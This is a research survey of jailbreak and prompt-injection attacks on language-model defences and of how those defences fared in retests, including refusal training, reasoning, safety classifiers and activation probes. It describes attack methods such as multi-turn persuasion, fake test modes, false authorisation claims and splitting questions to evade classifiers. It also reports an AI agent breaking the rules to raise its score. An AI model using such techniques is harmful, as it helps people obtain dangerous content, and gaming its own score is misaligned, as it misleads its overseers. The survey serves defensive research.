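Li, Han and colleagues (2024), at the data company Scale AI, next tested text attacks. For *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, they hired experienced red-teamers, people who attack systems to test them. The red-teamers, who could not see the model's weights or probabilities, could hold a conversation with it, whereas the automated attacks in earlier tests put everything into one message.

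The 240 requests came from HarmBench, and all four defended models were versions of Llama 3 8B. Their defenses were circuit breakers, Cygnet, latent adversarial training, and DERTA, which trains the model on its outputs. Each attacker had up to 30 minutes per request. If the first attacker only partly succeeded, a second started afresh, and a third could try if a reviewer rejected a claimed success. Finally, GPT-4o checked the successful answers.

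Li and colleagues also ran six automated attacks on the three open models, generously counting a request as broken if any of the six worked. Human attackers still succeeded more often, by 19.6 to 65.4 percentage points. Their success rate was therefore at least 19.6% on each model, including the one trained with latent adversarial training, although the developers of such defences had reported rates near zero.

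Human attackers succeeded against Cygnet 70.4% of the time. Zou and colleagues had reported a 0% success rate for every attack on Cygnet except the embedding attack. These figures are not directly comparable, because Li and colleagues did not run the automated attacks on Cygnet themselves, and the human attackers had more turns and more attempts. But most people use chat assistants in conversation, and about 92% of the successful human jailbreaks took more than one turn.

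Cygnet had withstood automated attacks better than plain circuit breakers, but the red-teamers had more success against it. Automated tests had therefore ranked the two defenses wrongly, at least for this kind of attacker. The average time for a successful attack ranged from 12.6 minutes against DERTA to 17.3 minutes against latent adversarial training.

### Twelve defences retested in October 2025

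By 2025, researchers had published many more defences, often tested only on lists of old attacks. Nasr and colleagues, a team that included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, chose 12 of them and adapted an attack to each. Three of the defences change the prompt, three train the model, four add a separate filter, and two hide a secret test in the system to reveal tampering. The team tested RPO (one of the prompt-based defences) and circuit breakers against jailbreaks, and the other ten against prompt injection.

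Their attacks belong to four families, which all propose inputs, score the results, keep the best and try again:

- Gradient attacks were represented by GCG. The team found such attacks unreliable and used GCG only on RPO.
- Reinforcement learning trains an attacking language model, which had no safety training of its own, to write better attacks. It had 32 sessions of five attempts for each case and could read the published description of the defence.
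- Evolutionary search keeps a varied collection of promising attacks and has a language model produce new versions of them, with up to 800 queries per case.
- Human attackers competed for prizes.

The trained defences did badly. The reinforcement-learning attacker succeeded on every HarmBench request against circuit breakers, and in every case against StruQ, which trains a model to keep instructions separate from data. Attacks on Meta-SecAlign, a version of Llama 3.3 hardened against prompt injection, had a reported success rate of 2% on AgentDojo, the standard benchmark. Evolutionary search raised this to 96%.

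In most successful attacks on these defences, the attacker's text imitated instructions from the system. Nasr and colleagues concluded that training on fixed or weak attacks does not generalise, and that only searching for attacks during training has produced meaningful robustness, for the attacks that the search covered. This explanation closely fits R2D2's results, but it fits circuit breakers less well because Zou and colleagues trained on harmful answers without including attacks.

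RPO, which adds an optimised protective text to the prompt, failed against 98% of reinforcement-learning attacks and 96% of gradient-based attacks. Data Sentinel, one of the two defences that use a secret test, had reportedly missed almost no attacks. But under the new attack, the model carried out the attacker's task with more than 80% accuracy, about as well as it did without a defence.

For the defences that can be added to any model, the results also depended on which model they protected:

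| Added defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, evolutionary search | GPT-5 Mini, evolutionary search |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 75% |
| Spotlighting (marks which text to trust) | 28% | 99% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching (repeats the user's request) | 21% | 95% | 69% |
| Protect AI (filter) | 15% | 90% | 81% |
| PromptGuard (filter) | 26% | 94% | 75% |
| Model Armor (filter) | 28% | 90% | 56% |
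| PIGuard (filter) | 0% | 71% | 49% |
| MELON (runs the model a second time with the user's task replaced) | 0% | 89% | 71% |

The fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even without a defence. Adaptive attacks did, though less often than on Gemini, and Nasr and colleagues expected a larger search budget to close much of the gap. PIGuard was the strongest filter, but it cut the share of ordinary tasks Gemini completed from 74% to 39%. On another model, attacks on MELON succeeded 76% of the time, rising to 95% when the attacker knew how MELON works.

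Meta-SecAlign's training also had some effect. It lowered the success rate of the fixed attack to 5%, from 35% for ordinary Llama 3.3 in the same tests, and raised the typical number of queries before the first successful adaptive attack from 14 to 37. That makes an attack slower and easier to notice, but 37 queries cost very little.

Nasr and colleagues warn against ranking defences by these results. They followed each defence's original test as far as they could, so the goals, the attacks and the number of tries differed from one defence to another.

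### The human competition

More than 500 people took part in the competition, which had 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes. Participants wrote prompt injections against AI agents. They could watch the agent's reasoning and actions, but they did not know which model they were attacking or whether it had a defence. Shorter attacks earned more points, which encouraged people to keep improving an attack after it had worked.

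At least one participant succeeded on every challenge, including 29 scenarios that the evolutionary search had also attempted. The search succeeded in 69% of those 29. This comparison favours people, because many of them worked on each scenario and the search had only one run. Of the three participants who attempted all 29, the best succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

Most individual submissions failed. Against GPT-5 Mini, between 0.2% and 1.4% of submissions succeeded, with or without a defence. These rates reflect the average participant more than the defence, since many submissions came from beginners or from people sending the same text repeatedly. In some pairs of challenges, submissions succeeded more often when a defence was present. On one model, the success rate was 29% without Spotlighting and 44% with it. Blocking users after a few suspicious attempts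 would have stopped many of these people, but the attacks that worked could still have spread.

The competition tested only prompt injection, so it is indirect evidence about trained refusals. The human test by Li and colleagues is more direct evidence about them.

### Activation Consistency Training

After these results, some developers tested their defences against adaptive attackers from the start. Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026) did this in *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, testing a defence that an earlier group had introduced for models that answer without written reasoning.

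Each training example pairs a plain harmful request with a jailbreak that asks for the same thing in disguise. The two prompts usually share only their last six or so tokens, which mark the end of the user's turn and the beginning of the assistant's. The training makes the activations at these positions the same for the disguised request as for the plain one:

$$\mathcal{L}=\sum_{\ell}\sum_{t}\bigl\lVert h(x_{\text{disguised}})_{\ell,t}-h_0(x_{\text{plain}})_{\ell,t}\bigr\rVert^2.$$

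Here ℓ runs over the model's layers and *t* over the shared positions, and *h*₀ again stands for the frozen original model. If the activations match, the model begins its reasoning in the same state as it would after a plain request, which usually leads to a refusal. The jailbreak training used about 100 pairs per model, plus 100 harmless prompts to preserve ordinary behaviour.

Shah and colleagues trained a separate attacker by reinforcement learning against each defended model. The attacker practised on 15 harmful requests and then had 40 attempts at each of 85 new ones. They compared the results with those of fixed jailbreaks:

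| Model | Fixed attacks, undefended | Fixed attacks, defended | Trained attacker, undefended | Trained attacker, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 12.2% | 4.5% | 94% | 1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.6% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 63.2% | 2.4% | 100% | 14% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 73.5% | 11.2% | 88% | 33% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 30.0% | 1.0% | 97% | 0% |

On three of the five models, the defence blocked almost every attempt by an attacker that had succeeded on nearly every request against the undefended versions. A rival method, which trains the model to repeat its original answer instead of its original activations, did as well on GPT-OSS but let through 15% to 57% of requests on the other four. When the researchers replaced the reasoning of models trained with the new defence with reasoning that favoured compliance, the models still refused at least 98% of the time.

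The same method did much worse against prompt injection. On Qwen3-8B, fixed attacks succeeded 0.7% of the time on average, while the trained attacker succeeded at least once in eight tries in 59% of cases. Across the five models, the trained attacker's rate ranged from 37% to 96%, though the highest rate is 100% in a second set of figures in the paper.

The jailbreak results are among the best for any trained defence, but the attacker may have been too weak to find the remaining failures. A strong adaptive attacker should do at least as well as fixed attacks. On GPT-OSS, the attacker trained for prompt injection succeeded in 37% of cases with eight tries, while the fixed attacks averaged 39% on the same benchmark. The same team built the defence and the attackers, and did not test attacks that use the model's gradients.

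An attacker who has the model's weights may be able to break the defence more easily. Shah and colleagues found that much of the defence on Qwen3-8B was a shift of the activations in a single direction. When they subtracted enough of this direction, the model complied with most jailbreaks again. The training also lowered scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by about 3 to 8 percentage points.

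### Attacks designed by AI agents

Adapting an attack to each defence takes skilled work, which is one reason many defences had never faced an adaptive attack. *Claudini* (2026) reports that AI agents can now do much of this work. The researchers gave agents such as Claude Opus 4.6 a library of more than 30 published attack algorithms and a fixed amount of compute. Each agent repeatedly proposed a new algorithm, coded and ran it, and used the result to plan the next one.

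In the main experiment, the agents practised on three small, unrelated models and never saw the target model, Meta-SecAlign. Their task was to find an input that made a model produce a random string of tokens. The researchers then used the best algorithms for prompt injection against Meta-SecAlign. On the version with 70 billion parameters, algorithms by Claude Opus 4.6 and by Kimi K2.6 succeeded in all 50 test cases, while the best earlier method reached 82%, even after automatic tuning. On the version with 8 billion parameters, the agents' best result was 92%.

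Nasr and colleagues had already broken Meta-SecAlign, reaching 96% with a different goal and a black-box search. The agents' attacks need the model's gradients, and they counted as successful if the model only produced one particular word. However, they took less human labour to develop. The agents mostly combined and tuned ideas from existing attacks, and they did far worse without the library. *Claudini* reports no fundamentally new algorithm and treats the result as a lower bound on what such agents can do.

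The agents sometimes raised their scores without solving the problem better. After about 95 versions in one run, Claude began using suffixes longer than the rules allowed and trying many random starting points, which raised its score but did not improve its results on new cases. The researchers therefore judged the algorithms on cases the agents had not seen.

They also directed the agents at GPT-OSS-Safeguard, an open OpenAI model that classifies text as safe or unsafe. The best new algorithm got it to pass 80% of 40 requests about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, compared with 48% for the best existing one. *Claudini* proposes that every new defence should survive this kind of automated attack before anyone believes claims about it.

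### Reported and retested success rates

The table covers the trained models. Most rows compare different attacks, and in several the requests, judges or number of attempts also differ, so the size of each rise is only a rough guide.

| Defence and date | Reported attack success | Retest | Retested attack success | Main difference between the tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R2D2, February 2024 | 5.9% (GCG) | Andriushchenko and colleagues, April 2024 | 100% | Different requests and judge |
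| Circuit breakers on Llama 3, June 2024 | 9.6% (embedding attack) | Schwinn and Geisler, July 2024 | 100% | Improved attack, 20 answers per request; needs the weights |
| Circuit breakers on Llama 3, June 2024 | 3.8% (average) | Li and colleagues, August 2024 | Between 20% and 70% | People, several turns |
| Circuit breakers, June 2024 | 3.8% to 9.8% (averages for two models) | Nasr and colleagues, October 2025 | 100% | Attacker trained on the defence, many attempts |
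| Cygnet, June 2024 | 0.8% (average) | Li and colleagues, August 2024 | 70.4% | People, several turns |
| Latent adversarial training, July 2024 | Near 0% | Li and colleagues, August 2024 | At least 20% | People, several turns |
| Meta-SecAlign, July 2025 (prompt injection) | 2% | Nasr and colleagues, October 2025 | 96% | Same benchmark, adaptive search |
| Meta-SecAlign, July 2025 (prompt injection) | 2% | *Claudini*, March 2026 | 100% | Different benchmark and goal; needs the weights |
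| Activation Consistency Training, May 2026 (jailbreaks) | 0% to 11% (fixed attacks) | Same team, May 2026 | 0% to 33% | Trained attacker, 40 attempts per request |
| Activation Consistency Training, May 2026 (prompt injection) | 0.2% to 39% (fixed attacks) | Same team, May 2026 | 37% to 96% | Trained attacker, best of eight attempts |

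## How well refusals hold in the models of 2025 and 2026

Most of the trained defences that other researchers broke in 2024 and 2025 were prototypes built on small open models. Companies were also changing how they trained their own products, using far more data and compute, and might have fixed weaknesses that the prototypes had not. The largest change was the introduction of reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer.

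### Deliberative alignment

Ordinary refusal training shows a model examples of what to refuse and leaves it to infer the rules behind them. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) attributes jailbreaks partly to this and partly to models having to answer without time to think through borderline requests. OpenAI therefore taught its reasoning models the text of its safety policy and trained them to reason about it before answering.

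The developers start with a reasoning model trained only to be helpful. They place the relevant part of the policy before each training prompt, and the model writes its reasoning and answer. A reward model, which is also given the policy, filters the results. The developers then delete the policy from the prompts and fine-tune the model on the remaining examples, so it learns to recall the rules. Finally, they use reinforcement learning, with the same reward model scoring the answers.

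Meta had done something similar for Llama 2, fine-tuning the model on cautious answers after removing the instruction that had produced them. OpenAI also trains on the reasoning, so the training covers how to get from a rule to a decision. In OpenAI's example, a user asks in a simple cipher how a website can take payments that the police cannot trace. In its reasoning, o1 decodes the message, identifies the cipher as a trick, checks the request against the policy and refuses.

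OpenAI compared o1 with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on StrongREJECT, a public collection of harmful requests and known jailbreaks. The test applies every jailbreak to each request and averages the scores of the worst tenth of the answers, so a model must resist nearly all the jailbreaks to do well. OpenAI reports that o1 was better than the other models at resisting these jailbreaks while still answering harmless prompts. *Paradigms and Robustness*, a talk that presents the same gains over GPT-4o, adds that the scores were still below 100%.

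These were static attacks, and they did not include the suffix from Huang and colleagues that worked on nearly half of requests to o1-preview.

### More time to reason

If reasoning helps a model refuse, more reasoning might help further. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested this on OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*. They varied only how long the models reasoned, and added no defensive prompts or extra training against the attacks.

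The first tests used arithmetic, where it is clear whether an attack has worked. The prompt told the model to ignore a marked passage, and the attacker controlled only that passage. The attack succeeded if the model answered 42, the correct answer plus one, or the correct answer times seven. Many-shot attacks worked better with more examples, but for any fixed number of examples, the success rate fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer. The same happened in most tests where the attacker hid instructions in a web page.

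On harmful requests, whether longer reasoning helped depended on the attack. It helped almost steadily against 35 fixed jailbreaks from StrongREJECT and other sources. But when the researchers gave an attacking model up to 25 attempts at each request, with feedback after every failure, it usually succeeded within a few attempts, however long the target reasoned. Many-shot attacks succeeded less than 5% of the time, but up to 25% when the researchers put the requests in the past tense, and more reasoning did not appear to help there either.

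Zaremba and colleagues blame ambiguity in the policy for these exceptions. The attacking model usually tried early on to remove the harmful purpose from the request, and an answer to the changed request might break no rule. The automatic judge could still count the answer as harmful, because it compared the answer with the original request. In one such case, the target model had only described in general terms how people used to plagiarise academic work.

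This defence of the model is fair for plagiarism. But some information is dangerous however the user asks for it, and an attacker who obtains it through innocent wording has still succeeded. Longer reasoning cannot prevent this if the policy permits the answer.

The researchers also had 40 people attack o1-preview without knowing which of five reasoning levels the model was using. Expert judges decided whether each answer violated the policy. The attackers needed an average of 11 attempts per success at the lowest level and 22.6 at the highest. Prompts that had worked at another level succeeded 36% of the time at the lowest level and 19% at the highest. Redwood's adversarial training had also roughly doubled the effort an attack required, and in both cases attackers who kept trying still succeeded.

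Reasoning also gives attackers a new target. Zaremba and colleagues found a prompt that made o1-mini cut its reasoning short, which left it much more vulnerable to many-shot attacks. The prompt was less effective on o1-preview, and a provider could watch for unusually short reasoning. At all but the lowest reasoning level, attacks also succeeded more often in the 5% of cases where the model reasoned longest than in cases of typical length. The researchers suspect that the model had become stuck in unproductive loops.

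Later work narrowed the claim that longer reasoning makes models more robust. Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found that small open models also benefit from longer reasoning, but that it makes them less robust when an attacker can read the reasoning. A longer chain of thought presumably has more places where harmful material can appear, even if the final answer is a refusal. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) reports that extra reasoning helps most when a model is already fairly robust, and proposes that it helps more the closer an attack's components are to the training data. If that is right, reasoning adds to the benefit of adversarial training but helps least against unfamiliar attacks.

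### Three Claude models and 7,826 requests

By 2026, reasoning models were standard, and automated attackers had improved too. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) tested Anthropic's Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with 7,826 harmful requests on subjects from fraud and malware to child safety. Open models modified not to refuse wrote the attacks. When an automatic scorer flagged an answer, five judge models from different companies assessed it, and the attack counted as successful only if at least four rated the answer harmful.

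Static obfuscation used six fixed disguises, such as encoding the request or presenting it as role-play. The persuasion attack, PAP, rewrote the request once without feedback, for example by adding an appeal to authority. PAIR and TAP repeatedly reworded the request based on the target's answers.

| Attack | Tries allowed | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static obfuscation | One per disguise | 0.17% | 0.04% | Not tested |
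| PAP | One | 3.0% | 0.4% | 7.6% |
| PAP, answered attempts only | One | 3.1% | 0.7% | 9.5% |
| PAIR (part of the requests) | Up to 12 rounds in 8 parallel streams | 7.7% | 4.7% | Not tested |
| TAP | A search tree three levels deep | 8.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% |
| TAP, answered attempts only | A search tree three levels deep | 10.1% | 9.7% | 12.1% |

The static attacks almost never worked in nearly 47,000 attempts on each of two models. That is real progress, since role-play and encoded requests were among the earliest jailbreaks, but it has not reached every model. Niloy and Rahaman (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, tested seven small open models without filters, trying each prompt once. Obfuscated prompts drew a harmful or partly harmful answer 62% of the time, though only 7% of the answers were fully harmful. Phi-4, one of the seven models tested,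 judged the answers, and the researchers had not yet checked its verdicts against human labels.

The figures of 10% to 12% for adaptive search exclude attempts that got no reply. Across PAP and TAP, Fable 5 gave no reply to 44% of attempts, compared with 9% for Opus 4.8 and 24% for Fable 5.1. Franco concludes that Fable 5's apparent advantage against TAP came mostly from declining to engage. The study was meant to test the models without a finished product's filters and monitoring, but it reached them through a hosted interface, where a filter could also have produced empty replies. The raw rates may therefore reflect filters as well as the models.

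The models differed much more in how well they resisted persuasion. On Fable 5.1, a single persuasive rewording worked nearly as often as a full tree search (TAP), but on Fable 5 it hardly ever worked. For both Fable models, just over half of TAP's successes came at the first step.

With PAP and TAP combined, the success rate was 5.8% on Opus 4.8, 2.7% on Fable 5 and 8.2% on Fable 5.1, so the newest model did worst. However, Franco used a newer attacking model for Fable 5.1, which may explain part of the rise. Franco argues that a stronger attacker should have raised every success rate by a similar factor, whereas the rise was far larger for PAP. This is not conclusive, because good writing may matter most when the attacker has only one try. Franco's caveats state that the gap between the two Fable models under TAP disappears once unanswered attempts are left out, but the study's figures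 are 9.7% and 12.1%. Franco has not retested Fable 5 with the newer attacker, which would show how much of the rise came from the change of attacker.

The rates also depend on how many judges must agree. Requiring all five to agree would lower the combined rates to 1.4%, 0.8% and 4.1%. If one judge were enough, Opus 4.8 would do slightly worse than Fable 5.1. Fable 5 does best under every rule. Franco also read a sample of Fable 5.1's answers to successful attacks and found that about a fifth began with a refusal or warning and then supplied the harmful content. A judge that read only the opening would have counted these answers as refusals.

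Success rates vary widely by subject. PAP and TAP together succeeded on 27% of phishing and ransomware requests to Opus 4.8 but almost never on the same requests to the Fable models. Fable 5.1 failed on 46% of requests about psychological manipulation, and Fable 5 failed on 22% of those about misinformation. TAP's success rate on child-safety requests fell from 10.2% with Fable 5 to 5.5% with Fable 5.1 even though the overall rate rose, so Anthropic may have repaired this weakness while another grew.

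### What a 1.4% chance per attempt means

Some newer models have lower rates. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures how often a single jailbreak attempt, of one or several turns, breaks a model's safeguards and gets help with chemical or biological weapons. For GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026, the rate was 1.4% for chemical weapons and 2.9% for biological weapons. The cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol had rates of 2.3% and 3.3%, and Google's Gemini 4 Neon had rates of 5.7% and 6.2%. These headline figures do not separate the model's own protection from any added by its provider's filters.

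An attacker can try more than once. If every attempt had the same 1.4% chance and the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in 100 would be

$$1-(1-0.014)^{100}\approx 1-0.244=0.756,$$

or about 76%. The attacker would have an even chance after 50 attempts.

Real attempts are unlikely to be independent. The 1.4% is an average, and some combinations of request and attack must be much more likely to succeed than others. Suppose that half the requests had a 2.8% chance per attempt and the other half could never succeed. The average would still be 1.4%, but 100 attempts would succeed on only about 47% of requests. Unequal chances always lower the success rate over repeated attempts, which is also why the Best-of-N curves rose so slowly. But an attacker who learns from each refusal can raise the odds over time, and one who finds a universal jailbreak no longer depends on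 chance. A provider may also notice the repeated attempts and block the account.

In Gray Swan's public competition of November 2026, 4,508 participants sent 5.7 million messages to 26 models, and 2.8% of the messages broke a model. Only 1,179 participants, about a quarter, broke any model. If each message had an independent 2.8% chance of success, someone who sent 100 messages would have had a 94% chance of at least one success. Many participants may have given up early, but the average was more than 1,200 messages each, so skill and shared techniques probably mattered far more than the number of tries. The success rate also varied by model, from 0.3% of attempts on GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% on Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

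### DeepSeek-V4-Pro

Other developers' models were much easier to break. In early 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania had tried 50 common jailbreak prompts on R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and that all 50 had worked. In May 2026, *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026), a study for FAR.AI, tested a successor, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism. The researchers used DeepSeek's official interface, so they attacked the service as the company ran it.

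DeepSeek-V4-Pro refused every request that the researchers made directly. Three simple attacks then succeeded on 98% to 100% of requests in every subject area:

| Attack | What the attacker controls | Effort | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pretended test mode without restrictions | The user's message | About 15 minutes | 100% |
| A false claim of special authorisation | The user's message and the system message | About 45 minutes | 99.6% |
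| A fake safety check placed at the start of the model's answer | Both messages and the opening of the answer | About 150 minutes | 99.6% |

Someone had already written the attack with the fake test mode for the earlier DeepSeek-V3.2 and posted it on social media, and it worked unchanged on V4-Pro. Like the suffix attacks of 2023, this fake safety check relies on the model starting its answer by complying.

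Struppek and colleagues do not state how many requests they used, how many tries each one got or who judged the answers. But they report that the jailbroken model kept nearly all of its ability in biology, chemistry and coding and gave detailed answers, so the attacks got more than nominal compliance. DeepSeek can block a known attack on its own service, but because it publishes the model's weights, it cannot fix copies that people have already downloaded.

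DeepSeek V4 Pro did much better on a different test. The cloud company Ubicloud gave it 93.5 points out of 100 for resisting PAIR and GCG attacks from JailbreakBench, a public benchmark. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 100 on the same test, although Franco's version of PAIR broke it on 7.7% of requests. JailbreakBench distributes ready-made prompts from both attacks, and if Ubicloud used those, its test was static. FAR.AI's reused jailbreak was also static, so a good score against one set of known attacks is weak evidence that a model will resist another.

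### The model and the service around it

Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (1 December 2026) introduced a Safety Index that combines five tests of harmful and harmless requests. One of them, AA-Safety-Adversarial, checks whether refusals hold under common jailbreak techniques. A model cannot reach the top of the index by refusing everything, because the score combines the share of harmful requests it refuses with the share of harmless ones it answers, though refusals get more weight.

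Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' own interfaces but runs open models locally, without safety classifiers. These are the conditions a determined user would face. However, the index then compares some systems that include filters with models that have none, and a closed model with weak refusals could score high because its filter is good. Artificial Analysis therefore distinguishes refusals by the model from blocks by the provider's interface. It has left more sophisticated attacks to later versions of the index, so even a high score would not show that a system can resist an adaptive attacker.

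The U.S. Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, tested whole products in spring 2026. Its investigators covertly asked ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok for help with a homemade bomb attack or an attack on the electrical grid. *AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that all four refused at first, but the investigators continued the conversations. According to Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026), it took under 12 hours to get information from each product that GAO judged feasible for an attack. Brinsa adds that a bomb squad commander checked the output.

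GAO tried only one scenario on each product and did not identify which product gave which answers, so its results cannot be used to rank the products. They do show that commercial protections could fail against people who simply kept talking. Such protections vary greatly in strength. In July 2026, FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reported that the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had held, while attackers could break those of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each.

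## Separate safety classifiers and the suspension of Claude Fable 5

The two systems that withstood FAR.AI's tests used safety classifiers in addition to the model's own refusals. These classifiers are separate models that read prompts or outputs and block those they classify as harmful. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), FAR.AI's full report on the tests, credits more than a year of work on such layers for the systems' resistance. Anthropic introduced its classifiers with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and OpenAI added several layers of protection to ChatGPT Agent that July.

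Developers added separate classifiers because refusal training had not stopped jailbreaks. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic tried a varied set of jailbreaks about chemical weapons on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The model's training alone blocked 14% of them, and adding classifiers raised this to 95%.

A classifier also has a simpler job than the model it guards. A chat model has to follow unusual instructions on almost any subject, which gives attackers many approaches to try. A classifier only has to classify a text. Its developer can also retrain it or make it stricter without changing the chat model. But a separate classifier protects only the developer's own service, not copies of a model that people have downloaded.

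### Constitutional Classifiers

Sharma and colleagues started from a constitution, a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. For chemical weapons, it permits explanations of high-school chemistry but not of how to purify restricted chemicals. They then had a language model without safety training write questions covering the list, with both harmless and harmful answers. They created more examples by translating these, paraphrasing them and applying known jailbreak techniques, and had a model invent further attacks. They also added harmless text from contractors to limit false alarms. If a new danger appears, the developer can add it to the list and generate new training data.

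One classifier reads the prompt. A second reads the answer as the model writes it and can stop it midway. Because it has to judge an unfinished text, the researchers trained it to predict, at every token, whether the complete answer would be harmful. For an answer of *T* tokens, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{next token}}+\sum_{j=1}^{T}\mathrm{BCE}(y,\,p_j).$$

Here *y* is 1 if the complete answer is harmful and 0 if it is harmless, and *p*ⱼ is the classifier's estimate after *j* tokens. BCE is binary cross-entropy, which equals −log *p*ⱼ for a harmful answer and −log(1 − *p*ⱼ) for a harmless one, so confident mistakes produce a large loss. The first term, weighted by λ, preserves the network's ability to predict ordinary text. As training went on, the researchers gradually replaced *p*ⱼ with the highest estimate so far, because in use a single high estimate ends the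 answer.

Sharma and colleagues aimed to prevent universal jailbreaks, not every harmful answer. They reasoned that a novice trying to make a weapon needs reliable, detailed help with many steps and cannot tell a wrong answer from a right one.

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and about 183 of them actively took part. They tried to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for up to $15,000 per report. Sharma and colleagues estimate the total effort at 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417. None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions with even half the detail that an unprotected model gave. The most successful participant answered six questions at full detail, counting every method they submitted.

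An attacker's chance of getting a detailed answer at every step falls quickly as the number of steps grows. In a simplified version of the researchers' model, the attacker has a 60% chance at each step. If ten steps were independent and partial answers were useless, the chance of getting all ten would be 0.6 to the power of 10, or about 0.6%. Real steps are not independent, and partial answers can help.

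The prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude's website, which was too strict for a real product. The red-teaming therefore shows that a very cautious filter can withstand sustained human attack, but not that a usable one can. Many of the best reports also succeeded more by fooling the automatic grader than by getting past the classifiers. Participants reworded a question until it was nearly innocent, or drew out very long answers that scored points for their length. These reports make the defence look weaker than it was. But Anthropic paid out once an answer reached half the detail, so participants had little reason to look for anything stronger.

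The researchers measured each layer's contribution on a sample of the participants' prompts. Attacks succeeded about 16% of the time on a model without safety training and 14% on one with it. Adding the input classifier reduced the rate to 2%, and adding the output classifier reduced it to 0.5%. The rates without classifiers were probably low because participants had distorted their questions to get past the classifiers.

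Anthropic then built a practical version from smaller models, with a much longer list of permitted content. When its classifiers covered only chemical weapons, it raised refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the cost of running the model by 23.7%. With rules for the prototype's wider range of weapons, the same method had a false-alarm rate of about 1.74%. The 95% resistance to jailbreaks was also measured on the chemical-weapons version, in an automated test.

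In February 2025 Anthropic opened a demonstration system to the public for about a week and challenged people to break it. Four participants got through all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

### The cheaper version of 2026

Further testing exposed two weaknesses in this design. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) traces both to classifiers that each saw only part of the conversation. An attacker could split a harmful question into fragments, scatter them through a harmless document such as a program's source code, and have the model reassemble it. An attacker could also have the model use innocent code words, so that its answer looked harmless to a classifier that had not read the prompt. Such tricks also made the model less capable. One cut Claude Opus 4's score on a set of difficult science questions from 74% to 32%, and another cut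 it to 49%. The difference suggests that attackers could find versions that weaken the model less.

Anthropic's answer was an exchange classifier, which reads the model's output together with the prompt. It needed 50% more compute than the older pair, so the next version had a small classifier screen all traffic and send only the suspicious tenth or so to a larger one. The final version replaced the small classifier with a linear probe, which reads the activations that the protected model computes anyway while it writes. At token *t*, the probe calculates

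$$z_t=W\cdot\psi_t+b,$$

where ψₜ is the list of activations from all the model's layers, and *W* and *b* are learned. For a model with 27 billion parameters, this takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Even a small separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion.

Training the probe raised a difficulty, because the labels apply to whole exchanges and a harmful answer may begin harmlessly. If every token of a harmful exchange counted equally, the probe would learn to give high scores to ordinary openings. The researchers therefore averaged the scores over 16 tokens and weighted the loss at each position by

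$$w_t=\frac{e^{\bar z_t}}{\sum_s e^{\bar z_s}},$$

where *z̄*ₜ is the averaged score. Positions where the probe detects nothing harmful then barely count. A confident false alarm counts heavily, as it should, since one flag ends the answer.

To compare the systems, Anthropic paid people to look for high-risk vulnerabilities, meaning attacks that answered more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model:

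| System | Compute, relative to the first | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Refusals on ordinary traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a larger classifier | 3.5% | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% |

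The new design clearly saves a lot of compute. The gain in robustness is less certain because so few vulnerabilities were found. At the first system's rate, 198,000 attempts would have turned up 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. The new design also accounts for little of the drop in the refusal rate. Cunningham and colleagues compare its 0.05% rate with the 0.38% rate from 2025, but their updated version of the older design had already reached 0.073%.

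Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system without finding a universal jailbreak. Participants in the bounty programme had also found none against the previous version, but experts outside the programme found some using automated tools and substantial effort.

### Google's probes

Google DeepMind arrived at a similar design for cyberattacks, where harmful requests look much like ordinary security work. Kramár and colleagues trained probes on the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash as it read prompts, and found that probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones. If a probe averages its score over the whole prompt, 100 harmful tokens among 100,000 make up only 0.1% of the average. One of the new designs takes the highest score instead:

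$$f=\sum_{h}\max_{j}\,(v_h\cdot y_j).$$

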